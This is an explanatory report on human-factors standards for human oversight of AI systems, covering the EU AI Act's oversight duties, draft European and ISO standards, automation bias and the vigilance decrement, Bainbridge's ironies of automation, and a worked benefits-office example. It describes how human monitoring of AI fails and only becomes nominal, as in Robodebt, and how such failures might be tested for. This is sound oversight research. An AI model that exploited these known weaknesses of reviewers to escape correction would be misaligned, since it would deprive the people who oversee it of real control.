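# Human-factors standards for human oversight of AI: designing review workflows, staffing them and paying for them

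## What overseeing an AI system involves, and what human factors studies

Human oversight of an AI system means that people monitor the system, judge its outputs and can disregard, override or stop it. Employers use AI systems to rank job applicants, hospitals to read scans, and public offices to propose decisions on benefits. Many of these organisations assign staff to check the results, some by choice and others because the law requires it. Like other work, checking can be well or poorly suited to the people who do it. Human factors, also called ergonomics, is the discipline that fits tasks, tools and organisations to human abilities and limits.

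HFES, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, has adopted the International Ergonomics Association's definition of human factors, which covers both a science and a profession. The science studies how humans interact with the other elements of a system, and the profession applies that science to design to promote human well-being and the performance of the whole system. According to the IADC Lexicon's *Ergonomics-human factors* entry, the same wording appears in ISO 6385, a 2016 international standard on the design of work systems. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 1993 policy was broader, covering training, staffing and personnel management as well as equipment and procedures. On that reading, human factors includes the number of people on a shift as well as the layout of their screens.

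The US Transportation Research Board explains the human factors approach using roads. Engineers can design the road and the vehicle but not the road user, so they have to design for that user. The same applies to a reviewer, a person whose job is to check an AI system's outputs or actions. An organisation can change the reviewer's screen, caseload and shift length, but it can do much less about how human attention works.

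*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a critique from within the discipline, objects to the habit of treating variation in how people work as a liability to be controlled through training, procedures, design and automation. It argues that these remedies would seldom work if people did not adapt them as they went. One reason to have a person oversee an AI system is that the person can respond to a case nobody foresaw, and a checklist strict enough to make all reviewers behave alike may remove that ability.

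### Laws, standards and guidance

Organisations that set up oversight encounter several kinds of document, which differ in legal force. The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is binding and requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

A standard is an agreed specification of how to do something. The European Union's 2012 regulation on standardisation describes such specifications as voluntary. Some standards set requirements that an organisation must meet before it can claim to follow them, while others only advise. *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) is a draft advisory standard from ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, which the German standards institute DIN published for public comment.

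A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission asks one of three recognised bodies, CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, to write. The Commission later publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. Using the standard is voluntary, and a company may show by other means that it complies with the law. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the law presumes that a system built to the standard meets the matching legal requirements unless the authorities prove otherwise. KAN's *Presumption of conformity*, a note from Germany's commission for occupational safety and standardisation, warns that even a standard referenced in the Official Journal may not cover every necessary aspect.

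The first example under the AI Act is EN 18286, a standard on quality management for providers of AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July that the standard was out and already called it harmonised. The legal presumption, however, starts only when the standard takes legal effect through a Commission decision in the Official Journal, which Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, dates to 14 October 2026. The counterpart on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft, available as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and open for public comment until 7 October 2026. A company that follows it today gains whatever good practice it contains but no legal presumption.

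Guidance is advice from an authority or an expert body. It is not binding and creates no presumption, but it can show how a regulator thinks. The most useful guidance on this subject is *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions. The document expressly offers no legal interpretation. By contrast, the Commission's draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk set out how the Commission reads the AI Act. The law firm Arthur Cox discusses them in its briefing *EU AI Act* (2026).

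### The four forms of human oversight

The EDPS defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system's operation, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues add that the person is there to reduce risk to a sufficient degree. Oversight can therefore be judged by whether it reduces risk enough. To do that, the person needs access to the relevant facts, the power to change the outcome, self-control, and intentions that fit the role.

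Without these, review is only nominal. The files record a check, but the reviewer had no time, information or authority to find a fault and correct it. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, is an example. It compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices. According to the EDPS, investigators found that many employees processed them without proper review, under targets that prioritised the number of notices over their accuracy.

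Oversight takes four forms, according to when the person comes in.

- In prior approval, nothing takes effect until a person agrees. A shop's software drafts replies to complaints, and a clerk reads each one before sending it.
- In alert-triggered intervention, a person acts only when the system raises an alert. A bank's software lets most card payments through and calls on an employee when one looks like fraud.
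- In continuous monitoring, a person watches the system as it runs. A driver keeps an eye on the road while the car steers itself.
- In retrospective review, a person checks outputs after they have taken effect. A supermarket's software orders stock overnight, and the manager goes through some of last week's orders.

These labels are not universal. DIN's draft has categories for the last three but none for prior approval. One of its clauses amounts to prior approval for a single use, because it concerns technical means of preventing unreviewed outputs from remote biometric identification, the recognition of people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. In a talk that Langer and colleagues summarise, the lawyer Anne Lauber-Rönsberg used the common terms "human in the loop" for approval of outputs and "human on the loop" for monitoring with the possibility of intervening. She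 also separated the form of oversight from its coverage, since people may look at every output or only at samples.

Each form of oversight has a different weakness. Prior approval is the only one in which a faulty output cannot reach anyone unless a reviewer lets it through, but the whole process then moves at the reviewers' pace. Alert-triggered intervention works only if the system raises an alert, and the EDPS points out that a system may register high uncertainty and still carry on if nobody built in a mechanism for handing the case over. Continuous monitoring needs sustained attention. Retrospective review copes best with large volumes, but the harm may already have happened, and cases outside the sample are never checked.

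### Workload, vigilance and automation bias

Mental workload is the demand that a task makes on a person's attention and memory, relative to what the person has available. It depends on the judgement required as well as on the material. In the EDPS's example, a reviewer can quickly confirm that a photograph shows a person driving, but needs longer to decide whether the same photograph shows a traffic offence. Overloaded reviewers do not use their power to override. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service ran an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories of support, and advisers could change its classifications. Excessive workloads, too little training and unclear rules kept them from doing so effectively, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. It is therefore unclear how much of the failure was due to workload alone.

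The vigilance decrement is the decline in a person's detection of rare events as time on watch grows. Oversight of an AI system can therefore get worse as the system improves, because fewer mistakes leave less to keep the watcher alert. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road, had been watching a television programme on her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that her distraction impaired her ability to respond in time, and that Uber's system did too little to ensure that she kept watch. A single crash cannot show whether the vigilance decrement or ordinary carelessness was to blame, but an employer who gives someone hours of uneventful watching should expect similar lapses.

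Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. It can affect people who are alert and looking directly at the error. In a 2023 experiment that the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions on a standard scale for reporting findings. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell significantly, even among experienced radiologists. Agreement rates alone are poor evidence of this bias. Auditors found that Spanish police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, an algorithm that estimates the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. That rate could mean that the tool is excellent or that officers accept its recommendations without thinking. Distinguishing between these explanations requires measuring how people respond to wrong outputs, as the mammogram experiment did.

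### Bainbridge's argument

Automation tends to push people up against these limits. The classic explanation, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), draws on process plants and cockpits. It describes a designer who thinks the human operator is unreliable and so automates as much of the job as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that the designer may have given little thought to supporting. Automating the easy parts of the job can also make the remaining hard parts harder.

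The operator of an automated system still has two duties, to watch the system and to take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new level smoothly, with as few adjustments as possible, while a novice makes it oscillate around the target. After a long time only watching the plant, an expert may control it no better than a novice. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the state of the process. Someone called in by an alarm can't prepare this way. Yet a takeover usually means that something has gone wrong, so the person needs more skill and a lighter workload than average.

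Watching an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge argued from vigilance studies that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. A more basic problem is that the organisation installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, and now asks the operator to confirm that it is doing the job well. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". No one can follow the computer's steps in real time, so the operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

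The most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, since their operators get the least practice on the job. The first people to supervise an automated plant rely on skills they learned by running it manually, and their successors will not have those skills.

She did not conclude that automation is a mistake. She cites a cockpit-simulator study that found manual control better for a single simple task but the autopilot better in the full complexity of a flight, so automation seems to help when the workload is high. In another experiment, a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

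Her cases also differ from most AI review because a plant keeps changing while the operator thinks, whereas a benefit claim or job application waits on the screen. Losing touch with the state of the process therefore matters less in such office work. But the loss of practice and the difficulty of judging a system that an organisation bought for its better judgement apply almost unchanged.

### An invented example: the benefits office

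In a hypothetical example, an AI system at a benefits office proposes decisions on 200 claims an hour. It refers 40 of them to a person, a referral rate of 20%, and each review takes five minutes. The other 160 decisions take effect without anyone reading them first.

For the 40, the office uses prior approval, meaning it neither pays nor refuses a claim until a reviewer agrees. It could add the other forms of oversight for the 160. A reviewer might read a sample of last week's decisions, a supervisor might get an alert when refusals suddenly double, or someone might watch the decisions as they are made.

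Bainbridge's argument applies to this office from the first day. The system refers the hard claims to clerks, such as those where income records contradict the claimant's declaration or where the claimant has no papers to prove hardship. (The EDPS gives both as cases that an automated welfare system should pass to a person.) Before the system arrived, about one claim in five was like this, and the other four kept clerks familiar with ordinary claims. Now every claim they open is hard, and clerks who join after the change will never have handled ordinary ones. The five minutes per claim therefore have to be enough for a hard claim, and an office that took the figure from its old average over all claims would set it too low.

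The manager of such an office needs to know which standards apply to the review work and how binding they are. The manager also has to decide how to divide reviewers and their training between the 40 claims that the system refers and the 160 that it does not, and work out what would limit the scale of review if the system handled 2,000 claims an hour next year.

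## The new standards and laws on human oversight of AI

The benefits office in the example would be running a high-risk system, because Annex III of the AI Act lists systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. The office's duties depend on whether it is a provider, a deployer or both. The definitions are in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act as amended this summer. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than private purposes. An office that buys a finished product is a deployer. An office that commissions a system and runs it under its own name is both, because putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use.

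### What the provider has to make possible

The duties in Article 14 fall on the provider, who must design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. This summary follows the article's original 2024 wording, as reprinted in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025).

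Oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. They come in two kinds. The provider builds some into the system, when that is technically feasible, such as a function that holds back a payment until someone confirms it. It identifies others for the deployer to carry out, such as a rule that a clerk reads every refusal. Either kind may be enough, or the provider may need both. Together they have to enable the people assigned to oversight to do five things:

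- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly, with whatever interpretation tools are available;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in the system's operation or stop it, so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

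The provider must do all this only "as appropriate and proportionate", and must enable people to oversee the system but need not show that they succeed. The wording on automation bias is especially mild. The German technical association VDE, in its guide *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), summarises this point as "prevention of automation bias", but the Act refers only to remaining aware of a possible tendency towards it, and a reviewer who is aware of the bias can still accept a wrong suggestion.

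Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, analysed the Act while it was still in negotiation and found it unclear how a system built to save money by deciding autonomously could meet such intensive requirements. They also note that the expert group that advised the Commission before the Act thought intensive testing of a system could make up for weaker human supervision, which would have eased the problem. Article 14 lets the provider scale oversight to the risk, but it contains no rule for replacing one safeguard with another.

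The strictest rule bars deployers of remote biometric identification systems from acting on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If a camera system at a stadium matches a visitor to a list of banned fans, two people must each check the match before anyone turns the visitor away. The two-person requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A mistaken identification in these areas can deprive someone of their liberty, and the Commission's 2021 plan for AI had singled out law enforcement, migration and asylum as fields where AI should never be the sole decision-maker. The exception waives only the two separate checks, so it does not by itself make the system the decision-maker.

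### What the deployer has to do

Under Article 26(2), a deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. VDE lists the first three but leaves out support, which is the most likely of the four to cost money every month. The overloaded advisers in Poland's employment service had authority but lacked support. An employer with advisers in that position would have trouble showing that it met the duty, even if it had a signed training certificate for each of them.

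The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions for use, ensure that the input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative, and suspend the system when risks or malfunctions arise. Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources and activities when carrying out the oversight measures the provider indicates, so employers can set shift lengths and team sizes within the limits of other law.

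Article 4, on AI literacy, covers far more people, applying to providers and deployers of AI systems in general and to all staff who deal with those systems. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, now requires them only to take measures that help develop literacy. Its preamble explains that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. The German learning platform AI Campus notes that employers no longer have to guarantee that each individual reaches a certain level.

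The change has a limited effect on the benefits office. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters falls under Article 4 alone, and a short course may be enough for them. The clerks who review the 40 referred claims also fall under Article 26(2), which requires them to have the "necessary" competence. What is necessary depends on the task, so a course that leaves them unable to judge a hard claim would not be enough.

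### When the duties begin

Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply to the office. The high-risk duties for Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and came into force on 27 July, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance firm, reported the new date while the text was still provisional, and the unofficial guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the final law contains the 16-month delay. The guide gives a 12-month delay, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, for AI in products that EU product-safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

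Parliament and the Council blamed the burden of compliance partly on late standards and partly on national governments that had been slow to set up supervisory and assessment bodies. Providers faced a legal duty without technical documents explaining how to meet it.

The Omnibus may also reduce what Article 14 requires of some products. A new Article 2(13) allows limits on specific requirements, including oversight, where product legislation gives equal or better protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and requirements this covers, so a hospital that buys AI for reading scans can expect the details to change. The limits can reduce the provider's duties in Article 14 but not the deployer's duties in Article 26, so the hospital must still choose and support competent staff. The AI Act's oversight requirements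 do not apply directly to cars and aircraft. The EU will instead write corresponding requirements into the laws for each sector.

Even before December 2027, the benefits office must comply with Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. Article 22 gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions that a machine makes alone. The office therefore already needs a legal basis under that rule for the 160 claims an hour that no person reads.

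### How oversight came to have its own European standard

Older articles, some only months old, cite EN 18229-1 for human oversight, which was correct when they were written. In February 2026, Part 1 of the planned series covered logging, transparency and human oversight together, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The working group had circulated a revised version in December, dealt with the last objections in early January and sent the text to the Commission.

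Logging, transparency and human oversight were then split into separate parts. On 11 March Serbia's standards institute registered a new Part 3 under the title "Transparency and human oversight". The draft of Part 1 that CEN sent out in May, which Slovenia's standards institute publishes, covered only logging. When the German project for Part 3 began on 29 May, its only subject was human oversight. Portail Qualité, the Luxembourg government's portal on standards and quality, now lists Part 1 as logging, Part 2 as transparency and Part 3 as human oversight. In February Part 2 had been accuracy and robustness, so "EN 18229-2" may refer to either subject, depending on the date of the reference.

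These registers record the change but not the reason for it. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the Commission now assesses whether each standard it has requested is fit for harmonisation before the public can comment. One possible reason for the change, though this is a guess, is that a standard on one subject is easier to get through this check than a standard on three. The content seems to have been kept, since the topics that VDE expected in Part 1, including risk management, measures for deployers and special rules for biometrics, all have clauses in the new Part 3.

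Part 3 could take effect before the benefits office's duties begin, but the timetable is tight. The public enquiry on the quality management standard EN 18286 closed at the end of January 2026 with 1,288 comments and too few votes in favour, yet the standard takes legal effect on 14 October, about eight and a half months later. If Part 3 moved at the same speed from 7 October 2026, it would take effect in late June 2027, about five months before the duties begin. It could easily take longer, because agreement may be harder to reach on human behaviour than on quality management.

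### What the European draft covers

The draft combines requirements with guidance. In CEN and ISO standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. DIN publishes the draft's contents list for free and sells the full text from €105.20. The list shows the subjects covered and roughly how much space each one takes, but not how strict the wording is. The interpretations below are based on the clause titles in that list.

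The first group of clauses ties oversight to risk management. A provider identifies risk scenarios and then a "reaction timeframe", which presumably means how long a person has to act before a fault does harm. Staff may have hours to catch a wrong refusal if the letter goes out the next morning, but only a second to respond to a fault in a moving vehicle. The next clauses cover choosing and documenting measures, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. For example, fraud software can block a card payment in milliseconds, before any clerk could step in, so it would need built-in limits or a quick way to undo the block. Article 14 has no exemption for fast systems, so the clause on infeasible intervention probably concerns how to protect people by other means.

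The next clause, "Overload and conflict", has the title most closely related to staffing of any in the draft. Overload may mean more alerts than a person can handle, and conflict may mean incompatible signals or duties. The clause after it concerns the review of oversight assignments, where a rule on periodically checking whether the right people still hold the role would belong. Both clauses share a single page with the start of the clause on categories of measures, so neither can go into much detail.

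The draft's categories of measures cover every form of oversight except prior approval. That omission is odd because, as Griesel and Matschak recount, the Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI included prior approval, in which a system's output takes effect only after a person has reviewed and validated it. The other forms it listed were review after the fact, real-time monitoring with the power to intervene, and design limits that make the system hand over to a person. The draft could be defended on the ground that a person who approves every output is making the decision and the AI system is only advising, but reviewers may stop looking in exactly that situation, which includes the office's review of 40 claims an hour.

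A separate clause covers measures that the deployer carries out. Its subheadings concern the conditions for relying on such measures, notifications, and limits on residual risk, which is the risk left after the provider's own precautions. Providers are tempted to lean on such measures because writing "a qualified person must check every output" in the instructions for use is cheaper than building a system that fails less often. A limit on residual risk could stop a provider from handing over a dangerous system with a promise that the deployer's reviewers will catch the faults. Whether it does depends on the clause's wording, which is not in the contents list.

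The draft has two clauses on automation bias, one on awareness and one on testing, which together take up no more than a page. The awareness clause follows Article 14, while the testing clause goes further than the Act's text. The draft then covers support for interpreting outputs and training material for the "designated person", its term for a reviewer.

The draft has separate clauses for four intervention functions: disregard, override, reverse and safe state transition. In the benefits office, a clerk disregards a proposed refusal by setting it aside and deciding the claim from the file, and overrides it by replacing it with an approval. Reversing undoes a decision that has already taken effect, for example by restoring a payment that the system stopped last week. The office needs this function for the 160 claims that nobody reads before the decisions take effect. In a safe state, the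 system might queue new claims for staff instead of refusing them automatically. A stop button that only switched the system off could leave claimants without payments they depend on.

The last group covers biometric identification, where the draft calls the people who check matches "manual reviewers". Besides the technical block on unreviewed identifications, the clauses cover the review process and interface, the reviewers' independence from one another, documentation and competency. Independence matters because two people who look at a match together, or can see each other's answers, provide a weaker check than two people working separately. The companion draft on logging has a clause on recording the people involved in these reviews, so an auditor might later be able to see who confirmed an identification.

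According to DIN's published scope statement, the standard is intended primarily for providers, meaning organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The presumption of conformity likewise applies to the requirements on high-risk systems, including Article 14, and not to the deployer's duties in Article 26. The manager of a benefits office that buys its software can therefore use the final standard to ask the supplier what reaction timeframe it assumed and how it tested for automation bias, for instance, but not to prove that the office has enough reviewers.

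### International standards and the NIST framework

ISO/IEC 42105, the draft international guidance on human oversight of AI, was a committee draft in 2025 and reached the next stage, draft international standard, by the end of that year. According to ETUC, it covers human control and monitoring of AI systems, and its ballot had an end date of 19 February 2026. There is no confirmation that ISO and IEC have since published the final version, so anyone citing it should check ISO's catalogue and call it a draft if no final version is listed. The public description of its scope does not show what guidance it contains on workload.

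It is based on ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems. ISO and IEC publish technical specifications when a subject is not yet ready for a full international standard. TS 8200 covers the machine's side of oversight, including whether people can observe the system's state, how the system moves from one state to another, and how control passes between the system and a person. It also covers the resources a transfer of control uses and how to handle uncertainty during it. The transfer needs its own design because an operator called in by an alarm, like the one Bainbridge describes, lacks a feel for the process. TS 8200 does not cover how many operators an employer should hire.

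ISO and IEC have also begun work on human-machine teaming, which is closer to the question of how to organise the work. The proposed ISO/IEC 25880 would set out requirements and guidance for organisations putting such teaming into practice. In February 2026 it was only a proposal, and a ballot on whether to start developing it was open until 20 April.

ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, is better known than any of these because outside auditors can certify an organisation against it. It sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies and processes an organisation uses to run its AI work. Top management must assign and communicate responsibilities and authorities, and the organisation must ensure that the people doing the work are competent. An auditor could therefore ask the benefits office who may overrule the system and how the clerks know they are allowed to. Certification does not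 create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. ETUC notes that ISO/IEC 42001 is not intended for harmonisation and that EN 18286 serves that purpose instead.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Under it, organisations should define and differentiate roles and responsibilities for overseeing AI systems, and define, assess and document their oversight processes and their operators' proficiency. NIST added a companion profile for generative AI in July 2024. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the framework can show an employer that nobody has been given the job of reviewing, but it has no method for checking whether a reviewer can keep up.

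### Do any of these texts set a number?

To draw up a rota, the benefits office needs to know how many cases a reviewer may handle, how long a case should take, and how many hours a reviewer should spend on the task. The new standards and laws contain very little guidance on these figures.

| Text | Force | Figure for caseload, time per case or hours on duty |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Binding law | None; requires two people per biometric identification |
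| prEN 18229-3 | Draft, requirements and guidance | Unknown; the contents list shows none |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Draft, guidance only | Unknown; the scope description shows none |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Voluntary specification | None in its stated scope |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary requirements, open to certification | None |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary framework | None |

The Act's two-person rule requires two people to check each identification, but it doesn't limit how many identifications each person checks. It doubles the checking work, yet a company could comply with two exhausted employees who each confirm hundreds of matches a day. Their competence, training and authority would satisfy the wording, and the only ground for objecting would be that they lacked the necessary support.

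If prEN 18229-3 contains a numerical limit, it is most likely to be in the clauses on the reaction timeframe or overload. A universal limit is unlikely because the standard applies to every sector. Five minutes may be more than enough to check an address but far too little to review a disputed disability claim. It would make more sense for the standard to give providers a method for working out a limit for each product, which customers would then find in the instructions for use.

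Other rules can fill part of the gap. Ordinary working-time law limits the length of the working day, although it was not written to address attention to a screen. Article 2(11) of the AI Act lets member states give workers stronger protection where employers use AI, and allows collective agreements that do the same. A union could negotiate a maximum review shift without waiting for CEN. Older ergonomics standards, written for control rooms and similar workplaces, are another source.

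### Checklists or experiments

Without figures, an auditor needs another way to tell effective oversight from nominal review. Langer and colleagues describe two approaches at opposite ends of a scale. One is a checklist, which an auditor uses to check whether the reviewer has been told about automation bias and adequately trained on the system's limitations, and whether there is a stop button. Checklists are cheap and familiar because audits of software and other products already use them. The other approach is an experiment, in which reviewers oversee the system for a set time while researchers measure whether they detect faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and override wrong decisions accurately.

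The checklist shows that the conditions for oversight exist, but not that oversight works. Poland's employment service would have passed an item on whether advisers could change the algorithm's classification. It is also unclear where a checklist should stop, since more items could always be added, for example on a reviewer's skills or on the maximum duration of an oversight task. Langer and colleagues mention maximum duration as something a checklist might one day include, so in 2025 they were not treating it as an established rule.

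Experiments test the right thing but cost much more. People trained in psychology or human-computer interaction have to plan them and interpret the results. A result from one setting may not hold in another. Watching a vehicle, for example, takes sustained vigilance, while checking job rankings may take training in ethical reasoning. An organisation also has to decide whether to repeat the test after every software update or change of staff. Some requirements have no agreed answer to test against. Fairness, for instance, has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once, so two competent testers could score the same reviewer differently.

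The benefits office has an easier task, because the rules determine the correct answer to many claims. It could test its reviewers with seeded errors, which are known faults placed among ordinary cases. Suppose it plants 20 faulty claims and the reviewers catch 15, or 75%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 91%, so the office would hardly know whether its review was good or poor. Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points either way would take roughly 290 planted claims. At five minutes each, those would take 24 hours of reviewers' time, which a team handling 40 claims an hour can absorb. Preparing 290 realistic faults and having an expert settle the correct answer to each would cost more. The result would apply only to this team and this version of the software.

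Langer and colleagues suggest combining the approaches by running an experiment when a checklist does not give a clear result. That condition seems too narrow, because a checklist can give a clear result and still be wrong, as the Polish case suggests. The organisations with the neatest files would then be the least likely to be tested. It would be safer to base the choice on the possible harm. An office that can stop someone's income should test its oversight with planted errors even if its paperwork is in order, while a shop that uses AI to sort customer emails could reasonably use only the checklist.

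The draft's clause on testing for automation bias could move European practice towards experiments, but its title doesn't specify who has to take part. If the provider tests the system on volunteers before sale, the result will be weak evidence of how tired clerks with a backlog perform. Oversight still needs a firmer standard than a checklist. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete, testable standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation can always argue afterwards that its oversight was the best possible. They expect the uncertainty to hurt small businesses without a compliance department most, and some may give up on using AI because of it.

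## Older human-factors standards and whether they carry over to AI

Engineers have used ergonomics standards for decades in control rooms, cockpits and hospitals, and auditors who want something firmer than a checklist can use them too. O'Hara, Higgins and Fleger (2012) report in *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model (NUREG-0711) Revision 3* that a 2004 count found 174 international ergonomics standards from ISO and CEN alone. Only a few apply directly to review work, and almost all of those predate the machine-learning systems that offices now buy.

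### Designing around the task and its users

ISO 6385, the general standard on work systems, has the designer start from the goals of the work, then decide which functions people and machines will perform, and only then design the jobs, equipment and workplace. Workers try out the result, and the employer evaluates it again once it is in use. Each job should be a recognisable whole with some variety, some freedom to decide and feedback on results, and it should neither overload nor underload the person. The job of a clerk who only clicks "agree" at the end of a machine's process, and never hears whether the claimant won an appeal, fails most of these tests.

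ISO 9241-210 applies similar thinking to interactive computer systems. The design team describes the users, their tasks and their surroundings, specifies what the users need, produces a design and evaluates it with them. It repeats these steps until the design meets those needs. At the benefits office, the team would watch clerks decide difficult claims and note which records they open before drawing a review screen.

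ISO 10075, which covers mental workload, distinguishes mental stress from mental strain. Stress is the sum of outside influences acting on a person's mind, such as the length of the queue or the difficulty of the cases. Strain is the immediate effect on that particular person. Two clerks with the same queue are under the same stress, but one who slept badly may be under far more strain. The harmful effects of strain include fatigue, monotony and reduced vigilance. The standard gives design advice on the intensity and timing of work and sets requirements, such as reliability and validity, for methods of measuring workload, but it does not specify a number of cases per hour.

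IEC 62366-1 is narrower and stricter. It applies to makers of medical devices and concerns use errors, in which something a user does or fails to do leads to a result that the maker did not intend or the user did not expect. For example, a nurse might misplace a decimal point on an infusion pump. The manufacturer describes the users and the setting, identifies use errors that could cause harm, writes scenarios around them and tests the interface during design. Before release, representative users must work through the dangerous scenarios in a final evaluation. A maker of scan-reading software could include a scenario in which a radiologist accepts a wrong "no finding", similar to the mammogram experiment that the EDPS described.

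### Control centres, readiness levels and autonomous systems

ISO 11064 divides control-centre design into five phases: clarification, analysis, conceptual design, detailed design and construction, and operation with feedback. It covers room layout, workstations, displays, lighting, noise and the management of the centre. In *Use of ANSI/HFES Human Readiness Level to Ensure Safety in Automation*, Johnsen and Aminoff (2024) report that in the Norwegian oil and gas industry, the cost of a change rises exponentially from one phase to the next. They also cite research that attributes 50% to 80% of accidents to poor design that weakened operators' grasp of the situation. That range reflects what investigators blamed afterwards. Estimating how many accidents the standard prevents would require comparing similar plants that did and did not follow it.

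ANSI/HFES 400, an American standard from 2021, scores how ready a project's technology is for human use. It complements NASA's older scale of technology readiness. Levels 1 to 3 cover concepts and human requirements, levels 4 to 6 cover prototypes tested with growing realism, and levels 7 to 9 cover testing and use in real operations. Each level has trigger questions and exit criteria. A system reaches level 9 only after people have used it successfully in operation while the organisation systematically monitored their performance with it. The standard does not prescribe methods, so a specialist has to adapt it to each field.

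Johnsen and Aminoff tried the human readiness scale on an autonomous ferry that staff would monitor from shore. The technology was at level 4 or 5 on NASA's technology readiness scale, but the project only partly met human readiness levels 1 and 2, even though the team had done a good deal of human-factors work. The team then filled the gaps by documenting how the operator's role would change and where people might err or misuse the system, and by choosing measures such as workload and reliance on the automation. This was a single project, and its assessors favoured the scale. The trial showed that the scale can expose missing groundwork, but it did not measure whether operators supervised the ferry any better.

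The technical report ISO/TR 9241-810 on robotic, intelligent and autonomous systems, published in Europe as CEN's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2022), is the only document in this group that deals with AI directly. According to the report, earlier standards on human-system interaction treat the machine as a tool, whereas the new systems are probabilistic, social and more connected, and may work with people as members of a team. The report describes issues and leaves solutions to later standards. An 11-page annex covers the changes that existing ergonomics standards need. In the slides *Evolution of Human Factors standards*, Earthy, chair of the responsible ISO subcommittee, suggests performance standards for acceptable delay and for who has authority to override, and says that human-centred design must become more dynamic because some agents learn.

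### NUREG-0711, element by element

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has the most complete review process. Its staff use the *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711), last revised in 2012, to review applications for construction permits, operating licences, design certifications and licence amendments. The NRC started from studies of Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and other accidents, which found that poor control rooms, procedures and training contribute significantly to accidents. The review has 12 elements, which begin with the plant's goals and work down to individual screens and staff positions.

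For programme management, the applicant needs a qualified human-factors team whose powers include holding back a faulty product until the problem is fixed. The team works from the start of design to the end of start-up testing and logs every unresolved issue.

In an *operating experience review*, the applicant examines earlier plants and interviews their staff about what went wrong and what worked. If the applicant plans to use technology that the earlier plants lacked, it looks for other facilities that already use that technology. The benefits office could do the same by reading its own appeal files and calling another office that runs the same software.

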